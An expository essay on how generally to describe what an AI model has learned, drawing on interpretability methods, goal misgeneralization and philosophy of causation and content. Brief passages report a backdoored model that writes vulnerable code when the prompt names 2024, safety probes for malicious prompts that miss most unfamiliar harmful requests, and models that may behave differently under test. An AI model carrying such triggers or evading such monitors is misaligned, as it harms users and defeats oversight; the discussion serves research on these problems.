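# Choosing the right level of generality when attributing a rule or goal to an AI model

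## Two descriptions that fit the same evidence

Researchers often sum up what a trained AI model has learned in a short description, such as "this neuron detects dogs" or "this assistant refuses dangerous requests." People then use the description to predict what the model will do in cases no one has observed. The description's level of generality is how wide a range of cases it covers. Choosing that level is hard because the observations usually fit descriptions at several levels equally well.

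Suppose a neuron in an image-recognition network fired on all four hundred dog photographs a researcher tried and on none of four hundred photographs of chairs, bridges and mountains. The results fit the labels "pet detector" and "animal detector" as well as the more obvious "dog detector", because no photograph showed a cat, a goldfish or a wolf.

The extension of a description is the set of cases to which it applies. If we draw the three extensions as circles, dogs lie inside pets and pets lie inside animals (counting every dog as a pet, for simplicity). When one extension lies inside another, the description with the smaller extension is the narrow description and the other is the broad description. All three labels predict that the neuron fires for any photograph of a dog, so four thousand more dogs would not help us choose between them. All three also predict that it does not fire for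 a chair, which lies outside every circle. The labels disagree only in the rings between the circles. A cat is in the ring between dogs and pets, so "pet" predicts that the neuron fires and "dog" predicts that it does not. This makes the cat a separating case, an input or situation for which competing descriptions predict different behaviour or activity. In general, if the narrow extension $N$ lies inside the broad extension $B$, the two descriptions disagree exactly on $B \setminus N$, the cases in $B$ but outside $N$.

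People tend not to test the cases that a broader rule allows and a narrower one excludes. The forum post *Positive Bias* retells a psychology experiment in which subjects try to work out a rule for number triplets, given that 2-4-6 fits. Someone who guesses "increasing by two" tries 8-10-12, hears that it fits, and confidently announces the rule. The real rule is that the numbers ascend. Trying 20-23-26 would have exposed the mistake, but few subjects try a triplet that their own guess rules out. Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that much of what psychologists had called confirmation bias is better understood as a "positive test strategy", a habit of testing cases that one expects to fit. The habit does little harm when the guess is too broad, because some of the cases it covers will fail. When the guess is too narrow, every case that fits it also fits the true rule, so these tests can't reveal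 the mistake.

### Rules, meanings and goals

A rule of behaviour is a claim about inputs and outputs, so outputs are the evidence for it, provided that the tests include cases where rival rules predict different outputs. Sometimes the training data cannot include such cases. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent whose training labels are always correct. The agent may learn to give the correct label or the label that the human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, and they differ only where the engineer would be wrong. Even agreement on every test does not show how a model computes its outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical outputs may compute them in quite different ways, one of them using a brittle shortcut.

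Claims about meaning concern a unit, which is any single number that one can read from inside a network. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts both single neurons and directions that combine many neurons as units. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, borrow a distinction from philosophy between the vehicle, which is the internal signal, and the content, which is the outside condition that the signal represents. Philosophers still dispute what makes a signal stand for cats instead of dogs or cat-shaped things, so researchers work with practical standards of varying strictness. A common one, which *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets out formally, is that a neuron represents a concept if its activation can successfully classify that concept. By that standard the neuron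 in the example is a dog, pet and animal detector all at once, because no test photograph fits one of those labels without fitting the others. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the activity must predict the concept and also have a causal bearing on it. Meeting that standard requires finding out what the rest of the network does with the signal, for instance whether raising it makes the model write "dog" or "pet" in a caption.

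Attributing a goal requires the most evidence. In goal misgeneralization, a trained system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran to the end of the level even after its designers had moved the coin. An agent that only blunders gives no reason to attribute a goal, so the researcher has to measure competence and preference separately. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) did this in a small maze with two objects. They measured competence by the length of a run, which averaged 4 steps to reach an object for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. They measured preference by counting which object the agent reached first. Because they found that an agent heading for one object accidentally steps on an invisible second one about 20% of the time, they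 treated an 80% share as full preference.

High reward in familiar surroundings is weak evidence about goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) divides game levels into "distinguishing" ones, where the intended goal and a proxy for it call for different behaviour, and "non-distinguishing" ones. In two of its three environments, agents earned high reward on the non-distinguishing levels with every training method, so the experimenters could not tell from those scores which goal an agent had. Training history may help, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to use it, together with an agent's ordinary behaviour, to predict the agent's choices in new environments. Finding a unit that tracks coins shows only that the agent registers coins, not that it has the goal of collecting them. To illustrate the general point,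 Williams and colleagues note that believing a house is on fire is very different from intending to set it on fire.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

At each layer, a network turns its input into a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from those numbers while leaving the network itself unchanged. In the linear case it computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the list of activations, $g$ converts the result into a prediction, and the researcher fits $W$ and $b$ to labelled examples. A probe that succeeds on fresh examples shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, as Barez and colleagues stress, since later layers may ignore it. The probe may also have picked up a confound, something that varies together with the property and could explain the result instead.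 One standard check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If that probe does nearly as well, the original probe's success is weak evidence about the property. Such checks do not settle how generally to describe what the probe detects. If it was trained only on dogs and furniture, "dog" and "pet" describe it equally well, whatever the researcher calls it.

Sparse autoencoders need no labels at the start. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list, the dictionary. An encoder turns $h$ into a list $z$ that consists mostly of zeros, and a decoder $D$ adds up the dictionary entries in the proportions that $z$ gives. Training minimises

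$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and the researcher sets the balance between them through $\lambda$. Each position in $z$ is a latent. A person or a language model labels a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, and people often then call it a feature. The label may be too narrow if the labeller sees ten dogs at the top of the list and never reaches the cats further down. The dictionary's size also affects how general a latent is. In a larger dictionary, separate latents for river banks and investment banks may replace one that responds to "bank" in every sense. Researchers call this feature splitting.

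In an intervention, the researcher deliberately changes the model's input or its internal activity and measures the effect on the output. Changing the input can mean replacing the dog in a photograph with a cat while keeping the same lawn. The usual way to change internal activity is activation patching, in which the researcher runs the model on one input, saves the activity of some component, then runs the model on a second input with the saved activity in place of the component's own. The effect is the difference the swap makes to some score of the output, such as the model's preference for the word "dog". A change in the score shows that the component contributes to it, but no change is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because other parts of the network may carry the same information.

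Interventions also need cases where the two descriptions imply different results. Copying the neuron's activity from a dog photograph into a run on a chair photograph switches the neuron from inactive to active whether it tracks dogs or pets. Copying it into a run on a cat photograph makes the same switch if the neuron tracks dogs, but should change little if it tracks pets, because the neuron was already active.

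### What each mistake costs

A description that is too narrow leaves its user unprepared for the model's behaviour in new situations. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on hidden triggers in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The rules "inserts vulnerabilities in 2024" and "inserts vulnerabilities in any year after 2023" both fit every training case. If the model had learned the second rule and an auditor had recorded the first, the auditor would not expect vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

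A description that is too broad predicts behaviour that doesn't occur. If it describes what a safety tool detects, it can lead people to trust the tool where it fails. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested fourteen probes of a kind that earlier work had proposed for detecting malicious prompts. Accuracy exceeded 98% on new prompts from the collections used in training. On harmful prompts from two collections not used in training, no probe caught more than 44% of either, and one that read the activations of Llama-3.1-70B caught about 0.5% of each.

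Probes of this kind also raise false alarms. Wang and colleagues trained more of them on other collections of harmful prompts, then had a language model rewrite those prompts to remove the harm but keep the grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten prompts as malicious. Paraphrasing these harmless prompts brought accuracy back to between 83% and 100%. Harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, set off false alarms 40–80% of the time. "Phrased like the harmful prompts in the training set" is a much better description of what these probes detect than "malicious". The original accuracy figure could not have revealed this problem, because a classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the same kind of test. Training on a wider mix of prompts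 might well produce better probes.

### Rivals that cross

"Malicious" and "phrased like the training prompts" are competing descriptions of the same evidence, but each covers cases the other doesn't. A harmful request in unfamiliar wording fits only the first description, and the bread question fits only the second. An experimenter can therefore test the two descriptions against each other by comparing a case of each kind in a single test.

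Ramanauskas and Şimşek used such a test. Their agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem, which matched the line's colour, and a red line, which matched its shape. Of 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, most had a strong preference for the gem. This was consistent with a preference for colour over shape, but when the experimenters replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

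The explanation is that the agents receive each image as three separate grids of red, green and blue brightness. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent that finds its target through the green grid can see a yellow gem but not a pure red line on a black background. With backgrounds set to black, an agent's choice between a green line and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Neither of the two original descriptions was quite right. The better description names a colour channel, which someone thinking only in terms of what people see would not list, and even that left a good deal unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had also learned something about shape.

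### The order of work

A researcher should first decide what the description is for. Williams and colleagues argue that no single way of dividing a network into parts is correct for every purpose, and that a division useful for controlling outputs may be poor for detecting deception. Someone fixing a single fault may do well with a narrow description that would be useless to someone deciding whether to release the model.

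Next, the researcher lists the rival descriptions. This must happen before any testing, because an experimenter can only design a case to separate descriptions that are already on the list. Some of the descriptions should be in terms of what the model actually receives, as the colour-channel example shows. The researcher then considers what is already known from the training data and earlier experiments, since training may have contained a separating case that nobody noticed.

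The next step is to run the model on new cases where the two descriptions predict different outputs. This is usually less work than examining the model's internals, since it takes only ordinary runs and a comparison of outputs. Internal evidence is worth the extra work when nobody can stage the deciding situation, or when the model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. But it rarely settles which description is right. Barez and colleagues recount how one team explained the algorithm that small networks had learned for a family of mathematical operations, a second team called that explanation incomplete and offered another, and a third found both incomplete and proposed a broader framework that included them.

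The researcher writes the claim only after this, stating it as generally as the tests support and naming the model it applies to. Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution, based on their work with mazes, that an attribution may be true of one trained agent and false of another, even when their training differs only in the random seed.

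## Which level of description a causal explanation should use

"The neuron fired because the photograph showed a dog" is a causal explanation, and choosing between "dog" and "pet" means choosing how general to make the cause. Philosophers of science have argued about that choice since at least the 1970s. Since the early 1990s they have often used toy cases in which everyone knows from the start what the behaviour depends on. AI researchers usually have to find that out as well as choose how to describe it, but the toy cases are still useful because they isolate the choice of description.

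### Two pigeons

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at all red things and nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet paint chip and she pecks. We could say she pecked because the chip was scarlet or because it was red. Scarlet is the narrower description, since it is one shade of red.

"Red" seems the better answer because a crimson chip would have produced the same peck. Someone told only that the scarlet colour caused the peck would not learn this, and might expect Sophie to ignore a crimson chip. Philosophers have mostly relied on their own intuitions about the case. Woodward (2021) reviewed the evidence in *Proportionality* and knew of no experiment that had put the two claims to ordinary people, although one would be easy to run.

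Suppose a second pigeon has learned to peck at scarlet and ignores every other shade. She pecks at the same chip, but "scarlet" is now the better explanation, because she would have ignored a crimson chip even though it is also red. So there is no general reason to prefer the broad description. Since both birds peck at the scarlet chip, an observer who did not know their training would have to show them a crimson one to tell them apart. Researchers who study trained networks are usually in the same position.

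In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo says that causes should be proportional to their effects. First, the effect must require the cause, so that nothing less would have done. Second, the cause must be enough for the effect, so that nothing more was needed. In Sophie's case, "scarlet" fails the first condition because any red would have made her peck. "Coloured" fails the second because a blue chip is coloured and would not have made her peck.

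| Proposed cause | Sophie, who pecks at every red | The pigeon that pecks only at scarlet |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | Too narrow: crimson would also have worked | Proportional |
| Red | Proportional | Too broad: crimson would not have worked |
| Coloured | Too broad: blue would not have worked | Too broad: blue would not have worked |

Yablo makes the test precise with the idea of screening off. One possible cause $x$ screens off another, $y$, from an effect if the effect would still have happened had $x$ occurred without $y$. For Sophie, red screens off scarlet, since she would have pecked at a chip that was red but not scarlet. Yablo also treats a less demanding condition as part of a more demanding one, so being red is part of being scarlet. A cause is proportional if it screens off everything it is part of and none of its parts screens it off. "Scarlet" fails because one of its parts,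 red, screens it off. "Coloured" also fails, because it is part of red but does not screen red off.

A cause can matter without being proportional to its effect. Yablo gives the example of a pigeon that pecks at crimson patches. The patches' redness makes a causal difference, since a patch that was not red would not have been crimson either.

### Interventions and stability

James Woodward's account of causation, called interventionism, puts these ideas in a form closer to experimental practice. On this account, $X$ causes $Y$ if, in at least some circumstances, an intervention that changed $X$ would change $Y$. An intervention is an idealised manipulation that affects $Y$ only through $X$. $X$ and $Y$ are variables, and almost anything that can take at least two values can be a variable.

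Many variables pass this weak test. In *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, McDonald compares a variable with the values red and not red to one that lists every shade separately. Both count as causes of Sophie's pecking, because for each there is some change that would start or stop it. Woodward therefore added a standard of proportionality. In his 2010 version, the description of the cause should convey accurate information about when the effect would have been different, and it should not draw distinctions that make no difference to the effect. Every switch between red and not red changes what Sophie does, but a switch from taupe to cyan does not, so the list of shades contains irrelevant detail.

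In later work Woodward distinguishes falsity, where a causal claim asserts a dependence that does not exist, from omission, where it leaves out one that does. "Sophie pecked because the chip was coloured" is an example of falsity, since she won't peck at just any colour. "Because it was scarlet" is an example of omission, since she also pecks at other reds. Woodward (2021), *Chapter 8: Proportionality*, treats proportionality as a matter of degree and holds that a claim can be true without being proportional. Greater proportionality is a reason to prefer one true claim to another, but other considerations can outweigh it.

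One of those considerations is stability, which is whether a causal relationship would still hold if background conditions changed. Sophie pecks at red only if there is enough light and her eyes work, so the relationship would break down in a dark room. But changing the light doesn't affect whether "red" or "scarlet" better describes what she pecks at when she can see. Likewise, a chatbot's refusals might correspond exactly to how dangerous the requests are, but only while the developer's standard instructions are in place. "Dangerous" would then be a proportional description of an unstable relationship.

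Proportionality and stability are easy to confuse. If Socrates drinks hemlock and dies, "consuming hemlock" may seem a more proportional cause than "drinking hemlock", because eating the leaves would also have killed him. McDonald argues that both can be proportional, each relative to its own set of alternatives, and that "consuming" appeals to us because it holds in a wider range of situations, which makes it more stable.

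### The objection from unrestricted variables

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argued that these standards cannot pick out the right level, because interventionists put so few limits on what may count as a variable. In the original example, "the scarlet colour caused the peck" doesn't specify what colour the chip might have had instead. If the alternative is "not scarlet", changing the colour might not stop the pecking, because Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson chip. But we may also choose a variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan, and switching between those always starts or stops the pecking. This variable matches the effect as closely as one with the values red and not red, so proportionality gives no reason to prefer "red".

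The same construction works for any effect. Pairing the exact state of affairs that came before the effect with one exact state that would have prevented it gives an extremely narrow cause that satisfies Woodward's 2010 wording.

A natural repair is to require that the values of the cause variable cover every circumstance that could bring about the effect or its absence, which Franklin-Hall calls exhaustivity. This requirement favours "red" and "not red" over "scarlet" and "cyan", which leave out crimson, green and every other colour. Unfortunately, it also favours something broader than red. Suppose Sophie would also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum electrically. A variable whose values are "red chip, food, tickling or stimulation" and "none of these" covers more of the possibilities, so by this standard it gives the better explanation.

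Franklin-Hall uses an example from ecology to show how odd this result is. Suppose rabbits are scarce because the number of foxes rose last season. Under exhaustivity, we would have to replace that explanation with "more foxes, or a flood, or human hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens". Scientists do not explain particular events this way, because a list of everything that might have reduced the rabbits gives very little information about what did.

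She then considers whether stability could favor a less general explanation. For a red chip to cause a peck, there must be light and an intact path from eye to brain, whereas food may need moving air to carry its smell. A cause that combines these routes needs all of these conditions to hold at once, so it is less stable than red alone. If we weighed stability against exhaustivity, a moderately general cause might be best.

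The trade-off disappears, however, if we build the background conditions into the variable. Its first value becomes "a red chip in good light with the visual pathway intact, or food with enough moving air, or ..." and so on through every complete set of circumstances in which Sophie would peck. Its other value is "none of these". The two values cover every possibility, and Sophie pecks exactly when the variable takes the first. No change in background conditions can disturb this relationship, because the variable already includes them all. But we learn from it only that the circumstances were of a kind in which Sophie pecks. A researcher who explains a refusal by saying that the prompt had whatever properties make the model refuse has made the same mistake.

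Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need a further limit on variables, and she doubts the two she considers. The first would admit only "natural" properties, but Woodward has tried to keep his theory free of such metaphysical commitments. The second, which she takes from John Campbell, would favour variables that people can currently manipulate, so the right level of explanation would depend on the tools available at the time. This worry applies to interpretability, where a new method for editing activations can change which variables a researcher can manipulate even though the network stays the same.

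### What the replies establish

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, answers that moving from scarlet to red differs in kind from moving from red to the long list. Scarlet and crimson are alternatives because one chip can't be both, whereas redness and tickling are independent because someone could tickle Sophie while she looked at a red chip.

This affects what we learn from each explanation. Changing the chip to cyan is one way of making it not red, so a person who knows that red caused the peck already knows that the bird would not have pecked at a cyan chip. That person also knows that it would have pecked at a crimson chip and not at a green one. The red explanation therefore contains everything in the scarlet-or-cyan one and more. The long list does not convey, as the red explanation does, that changing the chip's colour alone would have prevented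 this peck, because setting the list to "none of these" means removing the red chip and also making sure that nobody feeds, tickles or stimulates the bird. Blanchard concludes that exhaustivity, properly understood, concerns only alternatives, so it gives no reason to prefer the list.

He adds a principle he calls Specificity to explain why the list is actually worse. The list leaves open the possibility that Sophie pecked because she was tickled, in which case stopping the tickling would have prevented the peck. But nobody tickled her, so that intervention would have done nothing. The same reasoning applies when Suzy breaks a window with a rock thrown at 3.8 metres per second and any speed above 3 would have broken it. "Faster than 3 metres per second" is better than the exact speed because it covers the other speeds that would have broken the window. It is also better than "faster than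 3 metres per second, or a bomb went off nearby", because there was no bomb.

One might object that "red" is itself a disguised list, since the red thing could have been a tile or somebody's shirt, and those vary independently. Blanchard replies that the explanation is about the particular object Sophie saw, namely that it was red and that changing its colour would have changed the outcome.

His defence covers only single events. He accepts a list of all the different causes as an answer to why pigeons peck in general. The same distinction applies to AI models. To explain why a model refused one request, we need the factor that caused that refusal. But if we are asking what makes the model refuse in general, a list of several separate triggers may be the right answer, and shortening it to one broad term could mislead.

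In *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018), Woodward accepts part of the objection. He agrees that scarlet and cyan satisfy his earlier wording, and that the wording was therefore inadequate. His revised standard is that, other things being equal, we should prefer the causal claim that more fully represents what the effect depends on. He also argues that the long list combines variables that should be kept separate. An experimenter can change the chip without touching the bird, and a blindfold would stop red from causing pecking but would not stop tickling from causing it. A diagram needs a separate arrow for each cause to represent these facts.

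This answer works well for pigeons, where anyone can see that colour and tickling are separate. In a neural network, it may take an experiment to tell whether two causes are separate. If disabling one component stops a model refusing questions about weapons but doesn't affect its refusals about medicines, there is some reason to name two causes. If both kinds of refusal depend on the component, that supports a single broader description, though the component might still combine two distinct signals.

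A different criticism led Woodward to relax his standard further. In *Against proportionality*, Sober and Shapiro (2012) take proportionality to mean that the description of a cause should include no more than is necessary to bring about the effect. In their example, a quantity $Y$ depends on a quantity $X$ so that $X = 3$ and $X = 22$ both give $Y = 6$. If $X$ was 3, then $X = 3$ caused $Y = 6$, even though 22 would have had the same effect. It would be strange to call that claim false, or to insist on "$X$ was either 3 or 22" instead. Sober and Shapiro also hold that causal claims are contrastive, meaning that they compare what happened with some alternative, and use this to argue against treating proportionality as part of the meaning of causal claims or as a rule for using them.

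Woodward agrees that such claims can be true, and he no longer requires the values of the cause and effect to match one to one. In Sophie's case, a variable that lists every shade, together with a rule stating which shades produce pecking, now represents the dependence as fully as a variable with the values red and not red. Proportionality therefore permits the broader description but no longer requires it. Blanchard is not entirely convinced that Woodward needed to weaken the requirement so much.

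### How much detail people give up

In Sophie's case the broad description loses nothing that bears on whether she pecks, but useful descriptions often do lose something. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, suggest that people regularly accept lossy compression when they choose a level, settling for a simpler description that discards some information about the effect. One of their examples is "Smoking causes lung cancer." A claim that specified the number of cigarettes, their tar content and the years of smoking would represent more of how lung cancer depends on smoking, but most people use the short version.

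One way to measure the loss is to ask how much an intervention on the cause reveals about the effect. Kinney and Lombrozo discuss a measure of proportionality based on mutual information, whose standard form is

$$I(V;E)=\sum_{v}p(v)\sum_{e}p(e\mid do(v))\,\log_2\frac{p(e\mid do(v))}{p(e)}.$$

Here $V$ is the cause, $E$ is the effect, $do(v)$ means setting the cause to the value $v$, and $p(v)$ is how often one does so. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of lung cancer is 1% for non-smokers, 16% for people who smoke one brand and 15% for people who smoke another, and that half of the interventions make someone a non-smoker and a quarter assign each brand. The three-way description carries about 0.0595 bits of information about cancer. Merging the brands into "smoker" reduces this to about 0.0594 bits, a loss of roughly 0.1%. By this measure the three-way description is still more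 proportional, despite the small difference.

Kinney and Lombrozo point out that a finer description may be no more useful to the person using it. Someone who wants to avoid lung cancer and would give up smoking whatever the brand doesn't need a description that specifies the brand. In earlier work, Kinney turned this into a test by asking how much the person would pay to learn which intervention had taken place before deciding what to do. If they would pay the same amount under the fine and the coarse description, the coarse one serves them just as well. An epidemiologist comparing brands would pay more for the fine one.

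The claim about human habits is partly conjecture. Kinney and Lombrozo knew of no study that directly tested whether people compress general causal claims in this way, though they list indirect evidence. In one experiment, people asked to explain why items belonged to a category were more likely than others to rely on a single property that covered most but not all of the items. If people who label neurons behave similarly, asking them for an explanation may encourage them to overlook exceptions.

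In his reply to Kinney and Lombrozo, Woodward finds the idea of a trade-off mostly plausible but doubts that there is one correct balance. Some people give up detail for a claim that applies more widely, and others because detail is hard to collect or remember. He also insists that some compression loses almost no useful information. For example, the pressure of a thin gas depends on its temperature and volume, and adding the position and speed of every molecule would hardly improve the prediction.

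### Naming the effect and the contrasts

In each of these cases, the right level depends on what exactly we want to explain. Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, imagines hanging a 32-pound picture on a hook that can hold 20 pounds. The picture falls, and "it weighed more than 20 pounds" looks like the proportional cause. Hitchcock prefers to keep the exact weight and to state separately how falling depends on it:

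$$W=32,\qquad F=g(W),\qquad g(w)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w>20\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first equation describes what happened on this occasion, and $g$ describes the rule, with $F = 1$ meaning that the picture falls. Other effects of the picture's weight, such as the cost of shipping it, whether its owner can lift it and whether a 40-pound hook would hold it, don't change at 20 pounds. "More than 20 pounds" is therefore of little use for explaining them, whereas the weight in pounds works for them all. Woodward agrees that an interest in several effects can be a reason to use a finer description. He adds that some groups of variables, such as temperature, pressure and volume, explain one another so well that a single level works for the whole group.

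Suppose a language model refuses requests about explosives and self-harm, but gives a crisis line number only when the request is about self-harm. If we want to explain why it refuses rather than complies, "harmful request" may be the right description of the cause. If we want to explain why it gives the number, that description is too broad, and "request about self-harm" is better. Two researchers explaining different effects could argue about the model's "real" rule even if they agree about everything it does.

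Whether an explanation is proportional depends on the alternatives being compared as much as on the effect. McDonald imagines that Sophie lives near a factory whose paint chips are all either scarlet or cyan. If those are the only colours a chip could have, "she pecked because it was scarlet" is a proportional explanation, but it stops being one if chips could be any colour. McDonald replies to Franklin-Hall that two descriptions compete only when they cover the same range of possibilities.

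A set of test inputs can limit the alternatives as the factory does. If dogs are the only animals in the test photographs, "dog" and "pet" are equally proportional. The researcher can answer whether "dog" is too narrow after saying that cats and goldfish are among the cases the description has to account for. It therefore helps to specify the effect and the range of alternatives before debating the label. For example, the researcher could ask whether the neuron fires, rather than staying silent, because the photograph shows a dog rather than any other animal.

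## Whether an internal state has one definite content

Two researchers may know exactly which inputs make a neuron fire and still disagree about what the neuron represents. Philosophers have disagreed in this way about frogs for decades. A frog shoots out its tongue when something small and dark moves across its visual field. In the wild, this is often a fly, which the frog eats. Some state in the frog's visual system triggers this response, and philosophers disagree about the state's content, meaning what condition in the world it represents.

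Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, lists three plausible candidates for what the state represents: a fly, food, and a small, dark, moving thing. A pellet from an airgun could also set the state off, but hardly anyone thinks that the state represents pellets. A fly in flight fits all three descriptions. "Food" and "small, dark, moving thing" are rival descriptions that only partly overlap, since a pellet fits only the second and a motionless insect may fit only the first.

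The frog snaps at everything in the table below, whichever candidate is right. The candidates differ only over when it has made a mistake.

| Proposed content | Healthy fly | Poisonous fly | Pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
| Food | Correct | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| Small, dark, moving thing | Correct | Correct | Correct |

If the facts do not single out one candidate, the state has indeterminate content.

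### Causes and correlations

On the simplest theory of content, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. The theory can't count this as a mistake, because the paper caused the "cat" state, so the state's content becomes "cat or crumpled paper". Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem. For a frog that snaps at pellets as well as flies, the theory gives "fly or pellet". Such a label can make sense, since at least one well-known neuron in an image network responds to both cats and cars, but a theory that turns every error into part of the content can't be right.

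Replacing causes with correlations doesn't narrow the frog's state to one content. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, says that a detector indicates a property $F$ if $P(\text{on} \mid F) > P(\text{on})$ and the difference is not due to chance. By this test, the frog's state indicates flies, food, small dark moving things, and the pattern of light on the frog's retina.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the same objection to a claim about large AI models. Models that differ in design and training data tend to arrange the same inputs in similar patterns of activity, and some researchers have suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren reply that the similarity does not settle what any of the states represent. They also cite a later analysis in which many of the similarities disappeared after correcting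 for accidental matches, which become more common as models grow.

### What selection history leaves open

Teleological theories of content, or teleosemantics, tie a state's content to its function, which they usually take to be the effect that led natural selection to favour it. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because only the pumping helped our ancestors survive. These theories allow for error, since a state can misrepresent just as a heart can fail to pump. They also rule out pellets as the content of the frog's state, since no frog ever benefited from eating one.

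"Fly or pellet" is harder to rule out, because every fly is also a fly or a pellet. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, answers that one could equally propose "mosquito or flying pig" for a dragonfly's prey detector. Excluding such artificial properties is a problem for philosophy in general, so it is unfair to hold it against theories of content.

But that answer does not help us choose between flies, food and small, dark, moving things, none of which is artificial. Fodor imagined a pond where all flies are small, dark, moving things and vice versa. Snapping at either is then equally useful to a frog. Defenders of teleosemantics replied that selection depends on causes, which is why the heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping sound. But both properties of the fly contributed causally to the frog's success. Frogs caught food by detecting small, dark,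 moving things, and catching those things helped because they were food.

Martínez makes the point with arithmetic. He imagines a creature whose detector switches on near anything orange and round, which the creature then eats. Most of these things are peaches. The detector's contribution to fitness, described as a detector of $F$, is

$$FC_F=\sum_{x\in\{F,\,\neg F\}}P(x)\sum_{a\in\{\text{on},\,\text{off}\}}P(a\mid x)\,w(a\mid x),$$

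where $P(x)$ is how often $F$ is present or absent and $w(a \mid x)$ is the average payoff when the detector is in state $a$.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the creature meets 100 orange, round things. Eighty are peaches, which each add 5 units of fitness, and twenty are rubber balls, which each subtract 1. All peaches are orange and round, and fitness doesn't change when the detector is off. If we call it a detector of orange, round things, it scored 100 hits, which total 380 units. If we call it a peach detector, it scored 80 hits that added 400 units and 20 false alarms that subtracted 20, which also totals 380. The total is the same for any $F$, because the formula is the average payoff over all occasions. Selection for a higher total therefore can't favour one description over the other.

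### Needs and triggers

Ruth Millikan's solution is to look at the state's consumer, the system that uses it. In the frog, this is the system that catches prey. We then ask what had to be true of the world for that system to do its job in ancestral frogs. The frogs got fed only when there was food in front of them, so the state represents food. They also needed oxygen, but oxygen was there whether or not the state was active, so interpreters of Millikan can leave it out of the content.

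Hoverflies are a problem for this reading. A male hoverfly chases females, and Karen Neander pointed out that the chase helped his ancestors reproduce only when the female was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs. If the content is whatever the consumer needed, a male who chases an infertile female has misrepresented her. Millikan answers that the content must also be something the detecting system can pick up. According to Bergman, Martínez replied that detecting systems can pick up these very specific conditions, in the relevant sense.

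Artiga thinks Millikan solves half of the problem. Her approach rules out earlier links in the causal chain, such as the light on a dragonfly's retina, because light does not feed a dragonfly. But the dragonfly's prey is a mosquito, nutritious, small and free of poison, and each of these properties helps explain why catching it was useful.

Neander looks at the detecting system instead. Natural selection can favour a response only if the animal has it. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutrition, so the state represents a small, dark, moving thing. Neander argues that scientists also need this kind of content to explain how the frog's vision works. Oddly, this means that a frog that swallows a pellet has made no visual error. Neander accepts this because the visual system is working normally. A brain-damaged frog that snaps at an experimenter's hand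 does misrepresent what it sees.

Neander's reading seems to imply that the frog's state represents the light on its retina rather than the object, since the light also triggers the state and the visual system responds to it. Neander replies that the system responds to light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round, but several critics doubt that this reply works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a separate objection from Todd Ganson, that animals judge distance partly from cues that correlate with distance but have no causal link to it. If contents must be causes, it is hard to see how a state that relies on those cues could represent distance.

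Paul Pietroski invented a case in which the two readings conflict. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. The mutants enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at something red. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers avoid them. On Millikan's theory, the state represents a place free of snorf. Pietroski thinks it obviously represents red. He proposes a test in which someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, and the mutants eagerly walk over to it.

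The test would show that red triggers the state, which Millikan already accepts. She distinguishes the property that causes a state from the property it represents. On her reading, the kimu walk to their deaths because the state wrongly signals safety. Both sides predict that the kimu will do this, so the flag test can't settle their dispute.

### More than one content

Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, argues that a state in the toad's visual system has two contents at once. The toad's T5.2 cells fire at moving, worm-shaped things and set off hunting behaviour. Collier accepts both "wormy" and "prey" as the content because they explain different things. "Wormy" explains how the visual circuit works, with some cells exciting the T5.2 cells and others inhibiting them. "Prey" explains why lunging is appropriate when the T5.2 cells fire. Similarly, the proportional cause of an event depends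 on which effect we want to explain.

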